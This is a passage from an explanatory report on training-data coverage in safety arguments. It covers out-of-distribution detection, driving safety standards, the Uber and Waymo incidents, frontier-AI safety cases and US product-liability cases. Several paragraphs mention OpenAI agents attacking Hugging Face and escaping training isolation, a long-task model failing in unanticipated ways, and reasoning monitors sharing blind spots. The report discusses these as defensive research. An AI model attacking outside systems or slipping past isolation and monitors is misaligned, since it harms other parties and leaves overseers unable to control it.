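| Accepts 80% of European plants | 1,900 | 150 | 226 |

Introducing the 95% threshold prevents 205 wrong answers but adds 675 refusals, or about three refusals per error prevented. Tightening it to 80% prevents another 164 errors but adds 1,575 refusals, almost ten per error. That may be too many for a hobby gardener but acceptable to someone who plans to eat the plant. The calculation assumes that the refused European plants are no harder to name than the rest. In practice they often are harder, so the same number of refusals would prevent somewhat more errors.

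Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers with detectors based on the classifiers' own output scores. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, so missing 300 of 500 unfamiliar plants is realistic.

They argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it represented dogs much like cats, so a distance-based detector did barely better than chance at flagging the dogs. Output scores measure uncertainty about which label to choose, which can be high even for a familiar photograph if it shows two objects.

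Common remedies helped only partly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. Training another model to be uncertain about a wide range of outside images improved its detection of unfamiliar images on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. Larger models did better, but even the largest, pretrained on internet-scale data, could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

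An input can also be unfamiliar without causing an error. Someone who photographs a European rose in unusual light would rather have its name than a refusal. Müller, Radev and colleagues therefore used the scores to predict whether a classifier would still be right, in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023). A higher score means a less familiar input, and the competence region is the set of inputs whose scores are below the threshold. They combined nine classifiers with nine scores on 32 tasks, each with one domain left out of training. The table gives median results for one of the better scores, which is based on distance from the training examples, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

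| Dataset | New images accepted | Accuracy gain from refusing the rest | Accuracy compared with familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four artistic styles) | 66% | 11 points | About equal |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 82% | 8 points | 13 points lower |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 87% | 2 points | 9 points lower |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals at new locations) | 37% | 32 points | 8 points lower |

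Rejecting the least familiar images raised accuracy on all four datasets, but its effects varied widely. On the wild animal images, this rule rejected nearly two-thirds, and accuracy on the rest was still 8 points below normal. A detector based on the highest probability accepted 85% of the wild animal images, and accuracy on those was 38 points below normal.

Detectors fail under shift partly because developers set the threshold on familiar data, and the same score may carry a much higher risk of error in the new domain. Developers can't check this without labelled examples from that domain. Müller and colleagues also tried to choose thresholds that would preserve the classifier's normal accuracy. This usually worked with one score, but the system had to refuse many more images, and accuracy still fell well short in a few domains. Classifiers trained with domain-generalisation methods were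 no more accurate within their competence regions than those trained in the standard way.

A fixed rule that requires human approval for payments would be more dependable than a familiarity score when a new task has familiar inputs, such as issuing refunds in the shop assistant example.

### Fixing one failure or the whole class

Adding data for an observed failure usually fixes only part of the underlying gap in training coverage. In *M4World* (2026), a detection system had trouble recognising trucks that haul trees. Training it on synthetic clips of such trucks helped it find more of them and had little effect on ordinary detection. This does not show whether the system also got better at recognising a trailer carrying a boat.

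Luo and colleagues showed improvement on new streets, which is stronger evidence than improvement on a rerun of the original failure. But this improvement was in handling pedestrians hidden by vehicles, and the researchers trained the models separately to stop at stop signs. The stop-sign training raised the rate at which the original version of one model, AutoVLA, stopped before the line from 10.0% to 89.7%. When they started from the version already trained on pedestrians, the rate reached only 59.9%. Fixing failures one after another may therefore become harder as the number of fixes grows.

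To find out whether a fix covers a whole class, developers have to define the class first and keep some of its members out of the new training data. For the snowplough, the class might be large vehicles standing on the road at night. Developers could add ploughs and gritting lorries to the training data, then test the car on tow trucks, road sweepers and fire engines. If the car improves only on ploughs and gritters, the wider gap remains. Even if the car passed tests on 20 randomly chosen kinds of vehicle from the class, it could still fail on up to about 14% of the kinds in that class, at 95% confidence.

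## Coverage claims in safety arguments

After filling the training gaps it found, a developer still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, and usually has to convince a regulator or customer too. To do this, it writes a safety argument, also called a safety case, which sets out claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers first wrote such arguments in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

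According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts that the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things they can't change. For a driverless taxi, the boundary should probably include the staff who respond remotely to the car's queries. The engineers then limit the argument to the operational design domain (ODD), and normally to intended use rather than deliberate attack.

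### Four claims and what defeats them

An argument that relies on training coverage needs four claims. The table uses a driverless car as the example.

| Claim | Evidence the developer might offer | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The stated domain includes the conditions in which the car will drive | A written ODD, with maps and weather limits that keep the car inside it | Snow that starts halfway through a journey, or a condition that nobody wrote down |
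| The training data represent that domain | Counts of scenes by weather, light, road and type of vehicle | A missing combination, or a property that nobody recorded |
| The car passes tests that sample the domain | Staged scenes, simulation and supervised driving | Test scenes from the same recordings as the training data, or a software change after the tests |
| Whatever the data and tests missed is rare, or something catches it | A long record without failures, a detector, a fallback or a human helper | A fleet so large that it often meets rare events, or a safeguard that fails in the same conditions as the car |

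In safety engineering, as in philosophy, a "defeater" is a reason to give up a claim or to stop trusting the evidence for it. A video of the car driving into a snowstorm shows that the claim about the domain is false. If the test scenes came from the training recordings, the car might still be safe, but its test score is no longer evidence of that. Developers can fix the first problem only by changing the car or the claim, but they might fix the second by testing the car on new scenes.

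The claim that training data "represent" real use is ambiguous, because it can mean that every relevant condition appears or that conditions appear as often as in real use. Suppose a parked snowplough at night appears in one driving scene out of 200,000. A million scenes that match real driving would contain five of them, probably too few to learn from. Adding 1,000 staged scenes would help the model, but ploughs would then be about 200 times as common in the data as on the road. A developer therefore has to state which meaning it intends, and may need one dataset for training and another for estimating the failure rate in use.

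For the last claim, the rate of dangerous failures from uncovered scenes is

u × f × (1 − c),

where u is the share of scenes outside coverage, f is how often the car fails dangerously in them, and c is the share of those failures that a safeguard catches. If u is one in 10,000, f is 10% and c is 90%, the result is one dangerous failure per million scenes. But a snow detector that uses the same cameras as the driving software may fail at the same moments. If c is really 20%, the rate is eight per million, although nothing about the training data has changed.

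Events that are rare for one car can also be frequent across a fleet. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles per week in the opening summary for its first school-bus investigation. At that rate, something a car encounters once in 200,000 miles happens to the fleet about ten times a week.

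Confidence in the whole argument is lower than confidence in its parts. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### What the current standards ask for

The main standards specify what a developer has to define, look for and justify, but none of them sets a fixed amount of data that counts as enough.

ISO 21448 (current edition 2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

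| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A stopped school bus, for which the car waits properly | An unusual trailer that nobody considered but the car avoids |
| Hazardous | Heavy snow, in which the developers know that the cameras work badly | A parked snowplough at night, which the car misses and nobody has tested |

Developers reduce known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with simulation, varied test drives and analysis of what might trigger a failure. Before release, they must show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set and justified. Once the vehicles are on the road, developers must keep watching for new hazards.

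Knowing about a scenario is different from having training data that cover it. Developers may know about snowploughs but have no pictures of them, or have thousands of pictures of a vehicle that nobody has listed as a hazard. A complete list of scenarios therefore does not show that the data cover them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and deals with the data more directly. It sets out a life cycle for datasets in which developers derive dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, look for ways the data could fall short, check the finished dataset, and maintain it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO reviews after a few years, so the contents of ISO/PAS 8800 are less settled than those of ISO 21448.

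Researchers at the University of York, including Habli, published a method in 2021 for building this part of an argument, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage developers produce evidence and fit it into a template for the argument. For the data, they set requirements under four headings:

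| Heading | Question for the snowplough example |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the scenes come from the kinds of road on which the car will drive? |
| Completeness | Do they include ploughs by day and night, from different angles and at different distances? |
| Accuracy | Do the labels mark each plough correctly? |
| Balance | Are there enough ploughs compared with cars and lorries? |

AMLAS also separates the data used for training, the training team's own tests, and final verification. The team doesn't see the verification data, which protects against tuning a model to its test but not against a gap that all three datasets share.

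The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the two meanings of "represent" into two requirements, completeness and representativeness. Its current concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in real operation. For example, a complete dataset for a system that finds runways in camera images would need to include low sun on wet concrete even if pilots rarely see it, and a representative one would include it about as often as they see it. EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications based on this work.

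UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider, but sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. Its most useful addition is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case. If a developer claims that its cars wait for stopped school buses, each car that drives past one counts against the claim, even if it hits nobody. The developer can then correct the safety case before a crash exposes the mistake.

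### The 2018 crash in Tempe

All of these editions came after the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, changing the label several times but never to pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

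The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

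Two claims in the chain were false in this case. Uber's design did not match the domain, because people do cross between crosswalks on the roads where it was testing. The company also relied on a person to catch rare failures without making sure that she was watching. Better training data might have kept the label stable, but the NTSB did not establish that a lack of such data was the cause. Even with unstable labels, a system that had kept Herzberg's earlier positions would have had a better chance of predicting her path.

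### Waymo's three recalls

Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 allow a closer test, because the company had to describe each failure to NHTSA. In an American recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect and a remedy. For software, the remedy can be an update that the cars have already received, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
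|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| What the cars did | Stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on too early | Detected deep water and slowed, but did not always stop | Entered closed zones and drove at speed |
| First remedy | Software update | Narrower operating domain | Software update and operational changes |

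The space for the cause is blank in all three of Waymo's filings, so they do not establish that missing training data caused any of these failures. However, the descriptions elsewhere in the filings show which claims in a coverage argument the failures put in doubt.

#### School buses

According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, its cars had a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. A car running this software could wrongly register that it was blocking a school bus it was waiting for, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the problem in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

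The older software had the same feature without this failure, so the defeater here is a change made after earlier evidence of safe driving. This counts against the simplest data explanation, that the cars had never learned about school buses. The new prediction method may still have learned from too few scenes with stopped buses, but the filing gives no information about its training.

The update did not end the incidents. In a letter, the Austin Independent School District said it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but the total had reached 24 by mid-January, as Ekbatani reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School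 Buses* (2026).

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote human assistant. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so human drivers are an imperfect standard for comparison.

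In November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's school bus update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

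The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most incidents happened after it, because the period after it is longer. Hypothetically, if there were ten incidents in the eight weeks before an update and twelve in the sixteen weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.75. But the recall was supposed to stop the behaviour, and a lower rate would still leave children at risk.

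Waymo's statement about citations could be strong evidence of later improvement. At Austin's earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of none in four school weeks would be e^(−6), or about 0.25%, if incidents were independent and the cars met as many buses as before. The months since March include many more than four school weeks. However, a count of citations may miss violations that nobody recorded or ticketed. A count of all encounters with stopped buses, and of how many the cars handled correctly, would be better evidence.

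#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. Because the failure was in how the car responded to water it had already detected, more pictures of flooded roads are not an obvious remedy. It is not public whether a trained model or a hand-written rule kept the car moving.

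On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. The restriction avoids the decision that went wrong, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. An unforecast cloudburst could still put a car in front of a flooded lane.

A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had identified "an area of improvement" and had decided on a voluntary recall (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

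#### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall covers two kinds of incident. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

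This recall fits the coverage explanation best, because a training gap would produce failures to recognise a sign or a zone. But the cause could instead be how the model learned, as with the traffic signs in the first section. And if a car sees the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else, the problem is its priorities. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which helps even when recognition is uncertain.

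The federal data mentioned earlier listed none of the Phoenix incidents, presumably because those data record crashes and a car can enter a closed zone without hitting anything. The filing shows that Waymo's pause in May followed failures, so it was more than a precaution about limited experience. A performance indicator that counted entries into closed zones would have revealed the problem the first time a car entered one.

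Waymo had offered freeway rides only since November 2025, according to EVwire. In a statement quoted by EVwire, Waymo said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and informed regulators before filing the recall. It started the software update on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The April restriction seems to have applied only to Phoenix, so the Bay Area incidents don't show whether the Phoenix measures would have worked.

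#### The overall record

Waymo's average safety record is good. The insurers' study described earlier found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers. According to Waymo's own figures, which the Los Angeles Times reports and which cover 170 million miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. On the school-bus case, WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the company's chief safety officer, who told NPR that he was proud of the record but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

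The recalls are compatible with the cars' safety record because failures that are rare per mile can still be frequent in the situation where they occur. Austin's 1.5 violations a week, divided by the whole fleet's two million miles a week, come to one in about 1.3 million miles, though violations in other cities would raise the rate. Violations this rare barely affect a per-mile statistic, but a parent cares how often a car that meets a stopped school bus drives past it. A low crash rate can support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers overall, but it is weak evidence that they handle every condition in their domain.

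All three failures also involved situations that a developer could easily list in advance, namely school buses, floods and roadworks. Waymo's cars already had software for dealing with at least buses and floodwater. In ISO 21448's terms, these look more like known scenarios that the developers wrongly believed to be safe than unknown ones. Repeating old tests after each update and counting near misses might have revealed the failures, while a search for missing scenarios would not necessarily have done so.

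### When the operating domain is open

A self-driving taxi can be limited to a mapped area, but users choose the tasks for a general-purpose language model, and some will connect it to tools or files that its developer has never seen. The developer can list prohibited uses, but the permitted ones have no obvious boundary, so it is unclear what the training data should represent or which tasks a fair test should sample.

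*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that companies developing the most capable models explain why they consider them safe enough to build or release. It covers these companies but not downstream developers, who build products on the models. This separation makes coverage claims difficult to support. An energy supplier that uses a model in a records agent, for example, knows what the agent has to do but not what the model was trained on. The model's maker has the training data but may not know about the supplier's task, so each needs information from the other to complete the argument.

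OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents that summer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

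OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training safety cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misbehaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes the operational part. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's outputs, such as to generate data for another model or to grade it, so that it can undo the effects. This tracing matters for coverage because the next model can otherwise learn the first one's errors.

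A safety case for training must cover a system that changes while the argument is in force, a problem that driving standards seldom face so directly. Tests on the current version support claims about that version, but training is meant to produce a different one. In Waymo's school-bus recall, a single software release undid safe behaviour. Developers of a model in training need tests throughout the run and a rule for when to stop, because one approval at the beginning can't cover what the model may learn later.

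#### How much weight coverage can bear

Coverage claims are worth keeping in a safety argument partly because people can check them. Someone can disprove "this agent's safety training included tasks with tools" by examining the dataset, whereas "this model is trustworthy" is hard to test at all. Anthropic's diagnosis that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations was a coverage claim, and it led to a specific remedy, although other causes remain possible.

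Developers can also use failures found in use to extend their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways its pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A company that keeps a record of such changes can at least show that its tests cover more than they used to.

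A deployment can also set limits on the domain when the model itself does not. The supplier could give its agent permission only to read and edit customer records. Its developers could then list the operations, record the kinds of request, and build most of the four-claim chain. Their argument would cover the safety of this agent with these permissions, not the safety of the model in general. It would no longer hold if somebody later connected the agent to the payment system.

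The same OpenAI account is evidence against relying on coverage to argue that the model as a whole is safe. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the failures, and new tests based on those failures don't show how many other kinds remain. A low estimate of unseen behaviour from an older model's logs is also weak evidence about a more capable successor. The logs can contain thousands of harmless sessions simply because the older model could not carry out dangerous actions that the successor can.

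Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues more broadly that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because commercial pressure is strong and there is no agreed way to judge safety arguments, he expects companies to continue dangerous work with approval. He also objects that blocking dangerous releases does not address other risks, such as the theft of research from a company that has released nothing. Long argues that applying established safety engineering to a highly capable system quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems, so the methods may not transfer.

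Westover's objection applies most strongly to safety cases used to justify proceeding, and much less to those used to justify stopping. Developers who find that a model's safety training included no tasks with access to money have good reason to withhold that access. In an open domain, searching for gaps and finding none is a much weaker reason to grant it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but considers them far better than present practice if fully carried out.

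Companies therefore add safeguards meant to work even when the model encounters something new. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated training environments and monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI relies more on isolation during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's behavior and on system controls after release. The July attack had already shown why isolation alone was not enough.

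Safeguards such as monitors raise c, the share of failures that are caught, and so reduce the need to describe every task in advance. But monitors can have coverage gaps too. If each of two monitors misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If developers built both from the same collection of past incidents, the monitors may miss the same unfamiliar actions, and the combined miss rate could stay near 10%. An evaluator can check for this by withholding one type of incident from the developers while they build the monitors, then testing both monitors on it.

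## Training gaps as product defects in United States law

If a self-driving car hits a parked snowplough, an injured person can ask a court to decide whether a gap in the car's training made it defective. Product liability law lets people claim compensation from companies that made or sold a defective product. In the United States, it is mostly state law developed by judges, so the rules vary by state. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Many claimants also sue for negligence, which does require proof of carelessness.

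### Three kinds of defect

Most states recognise three kinds of defect. The standard definitions come from the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. The table applies them to a driverless car that hits a snowplough at night because its training data contained no such scene.

| Kind of defect | What makes the product defective | How the training gap could fit |
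|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from the maker's own intended design | The data specification required 1,000 plough scenes, but a software error deleted them before training |
| Design | It matches the design, but the design is not reasonably safe | The developer never planned to include ploughs and still let the car drive on snowy nights |
| Failure to warn | Missing or poor warnings leave people exposed to an avoidable risk | The developer knew that the car missed ploughs and did not tell its owner |

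A training gap usually fits best as a design defect, because it normally follows from choices about what data to collect and is present in every car that runs the model. A typical manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc, affects only the cars that left the factory different from the rest.

The deleted plough scenes are plausibly a manufacturing defect because the finished model departs from the developer's plan. Such a defect can be widespread, as when a whole batch of tyres has the wrong rubber mix. The developer would reply that the specification describes how to build the model, not the model itself, and that every car runs exactly the version the company approved. That reply is weaker if the specification also required the model to detect 99% of parked vehicles at night and the model fell short. Developers who follow a method such as AMLAS write detailed data requirements that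 claimants can use to show a departure, whereas a promise to use "representative data" would be of little help to them.

A failure to brake can be evidence of a design defect but against a manufacturing defect. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that it had not designed Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to warn or brake in the circumstances of the crash. If so, the car worked as its maker intended, which is evidence against a manufacturing defect. The claimants' expert thought the same fact made the design dangerous. The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim before trial (Fortune, 2025) but let the design claim go ahead.

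A warning only helps people who can act on it. An owner who knows that the car fails to detect ploughs can drive it herself on snowy nights, but a worker standing beside the plough never sees the manual.

Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property. If the energy supplier's records agent merges the wrong accounts and the supplier loses only money, it will usually have to rely on its contract with the developer. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) points out that companies have long used such contracts to limit or shift liability.

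### Garcia and the meaning of "product"

A developer can try to end a case early by arguing that its software is a service, because product liability law does not apply to services. A federal court in Florida considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025, the court allowed her design and warning claims to proceed. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court rejected the service argument because her claims concerned features of the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than its ideas or expression.

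Commentators disagree about how much the court decided. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that it treated the app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both accounts fit a narrow reading of the ruling, in which the court accepted the app as a product for claims about its design, at a stage when judges assume the claimant's allegations are true. The case settled before any court decided whether the app was defective, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

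A gap in a chatbot's training is harder to classify than a missing age check. Suppose a developer's safety training left out long conversations with distressed teenagers. The gap would appear only in what the chatbot writes, so the developer could argue that the claim is really about expression. The claimant could answer that choosing the training data was a design decision made before the chatbot wrote anything.

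The next major test may come from twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and that it is unsettled whether design-defect analysis works for language models at all. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a ruling that gives the claimants some support. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the claimant in that case regardless of its content.

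### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. A court applying the risk–utility test weighs the product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The Third Restatement generally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk. States use different tests, and California allows claimants to use either.

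The consumer expectations test suits a claimant who has no access to the training data. Most people expect a driverless car not to hit a parked lorry, whatever its training data contained. The test gives less guidance when a product is so new that ordinary users don't know what to expect. Even the driver in *Benavides*, who thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, acknowledged that it could not stop in every situation.

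The risk–utility test deals more directly with training gaps, since courts applying it consider what the developer could have done about them. It is also harder for claimants, who may have to work out a better dataset for a model that only the developer can retrain.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the crash behind the best-known case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road, then reached down for his phone. At 62 mph, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian,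 but it neither warned McGee nor braked. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

The claimants did not need to show what was missing from Tesla's training data. One of their main arguments was about the operational design domain (ODD). Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could use it on the two-lane rural road where McGee crashed. The claimants' expert Alan Moore said that Tesla could have prevented this use in 2019, because the car already had data on its location and the class of road and could make Autosteer unavailable.

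Tesla replied that its system had no ODD requirement and that the driver was responsible for deciding where to use it. Judge Beth Bloom found it reasonable to infer that using such a system where it was not designed to work is more dangerous, even with a responsible driver. Moore had also shown that Tesla didn't leave every decision to drivers, since Autosteer would not run with a door open or a seatbelt unfastened. Because Florida uses the consumer-expectations test, the claimants did not have to prove a reasonable alternative design.

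The failure-to-warn claim also went to trial. The manual's warnings seemed clear, but drivers had to find the manual on the car's touchscreen. The claimants argued that the warnings were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports.

In August 2025, a jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict to mean that the jury accepted two theories of defective design, that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and that it monitored the driver inadequately.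 The blog also notes that in most states a driver with as much of the blame as McGee, the driver in this crash, would have recovered nothing, so it mattered that the claimants were bystanders.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states supported Tesla, asking the court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). Compensation was $42.6 million, so that limit would be about $128 million. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

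If the verdict stands, a developer that states a limit and doesn't enforce it will give claimants useful evidence. Some developers might respond by stating a wider domain or none at all. That would be risky under the consumer-expectations test, because a wider claim leads people to expect more of the product.

None of these rulings decides whether a training gap is itself a defect, and the question appears to remain open in American courts. *Benavides* concerned where people could use a system and how it monitored them, and *Garcia* ended before any finding on the design.

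### What a safer design would have cost

A risk–utility claim about the snowplough would compare the cost of each possible remedy with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose the fleet will pass a parked plough at night 1,000 times in its working life. It misses 40% of them, and one miss in 20 leads to a crash that causes $1 million of harm on average (all figures in this example are illustrative). The expected harm is

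1,000 × 40% × 1/20 × $1 million = $20 million.

The developer could have added plough scenes to the training data, kept the cars off the road on snowy nights, or had them slow down and signal for help whenever they detected an unfamiliar object.

| Alternative design | Effect | Cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | Cuts the miss rate from 40% to 4% | $3 million | $18 million | $15 million |
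| Narrower operating domain | Prevents 95% of the encounters | $30 million | $19 million | −$11 million |
| Abstention rule | Catches half of the misses | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |

Most of the abstention rule's cost comes from false alarms. 100,000 needless stops at $50 each cost $5 million, and engineering adds $1 million. The narrower domain costs the most because the company loses a winter of night-time fares. A restriction can be much cheaper if the car already has the information it needs, as Moore said of the Tesla.

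The claimant would probably propose the extra data. Once the developer added it, only $2 million of expected harm would remain, so a $6 million abstention rule that prevented half of that harm would not be worthwhile.

The answer changes if the court considers other gaps. Suppose the fleet also faces $20 million of expected harm from large vehicles that nobody has thought to list. Plough scenes might not reduce this harm, but the abstention rule would catch half of the misses. Added to the plough data, the rule would now prevent $11 million of harm at a cost of $6 million. Whether a safer design was reasonable therefore depends on whether the court considers only ploughs or unfamiliar vehicles in general.

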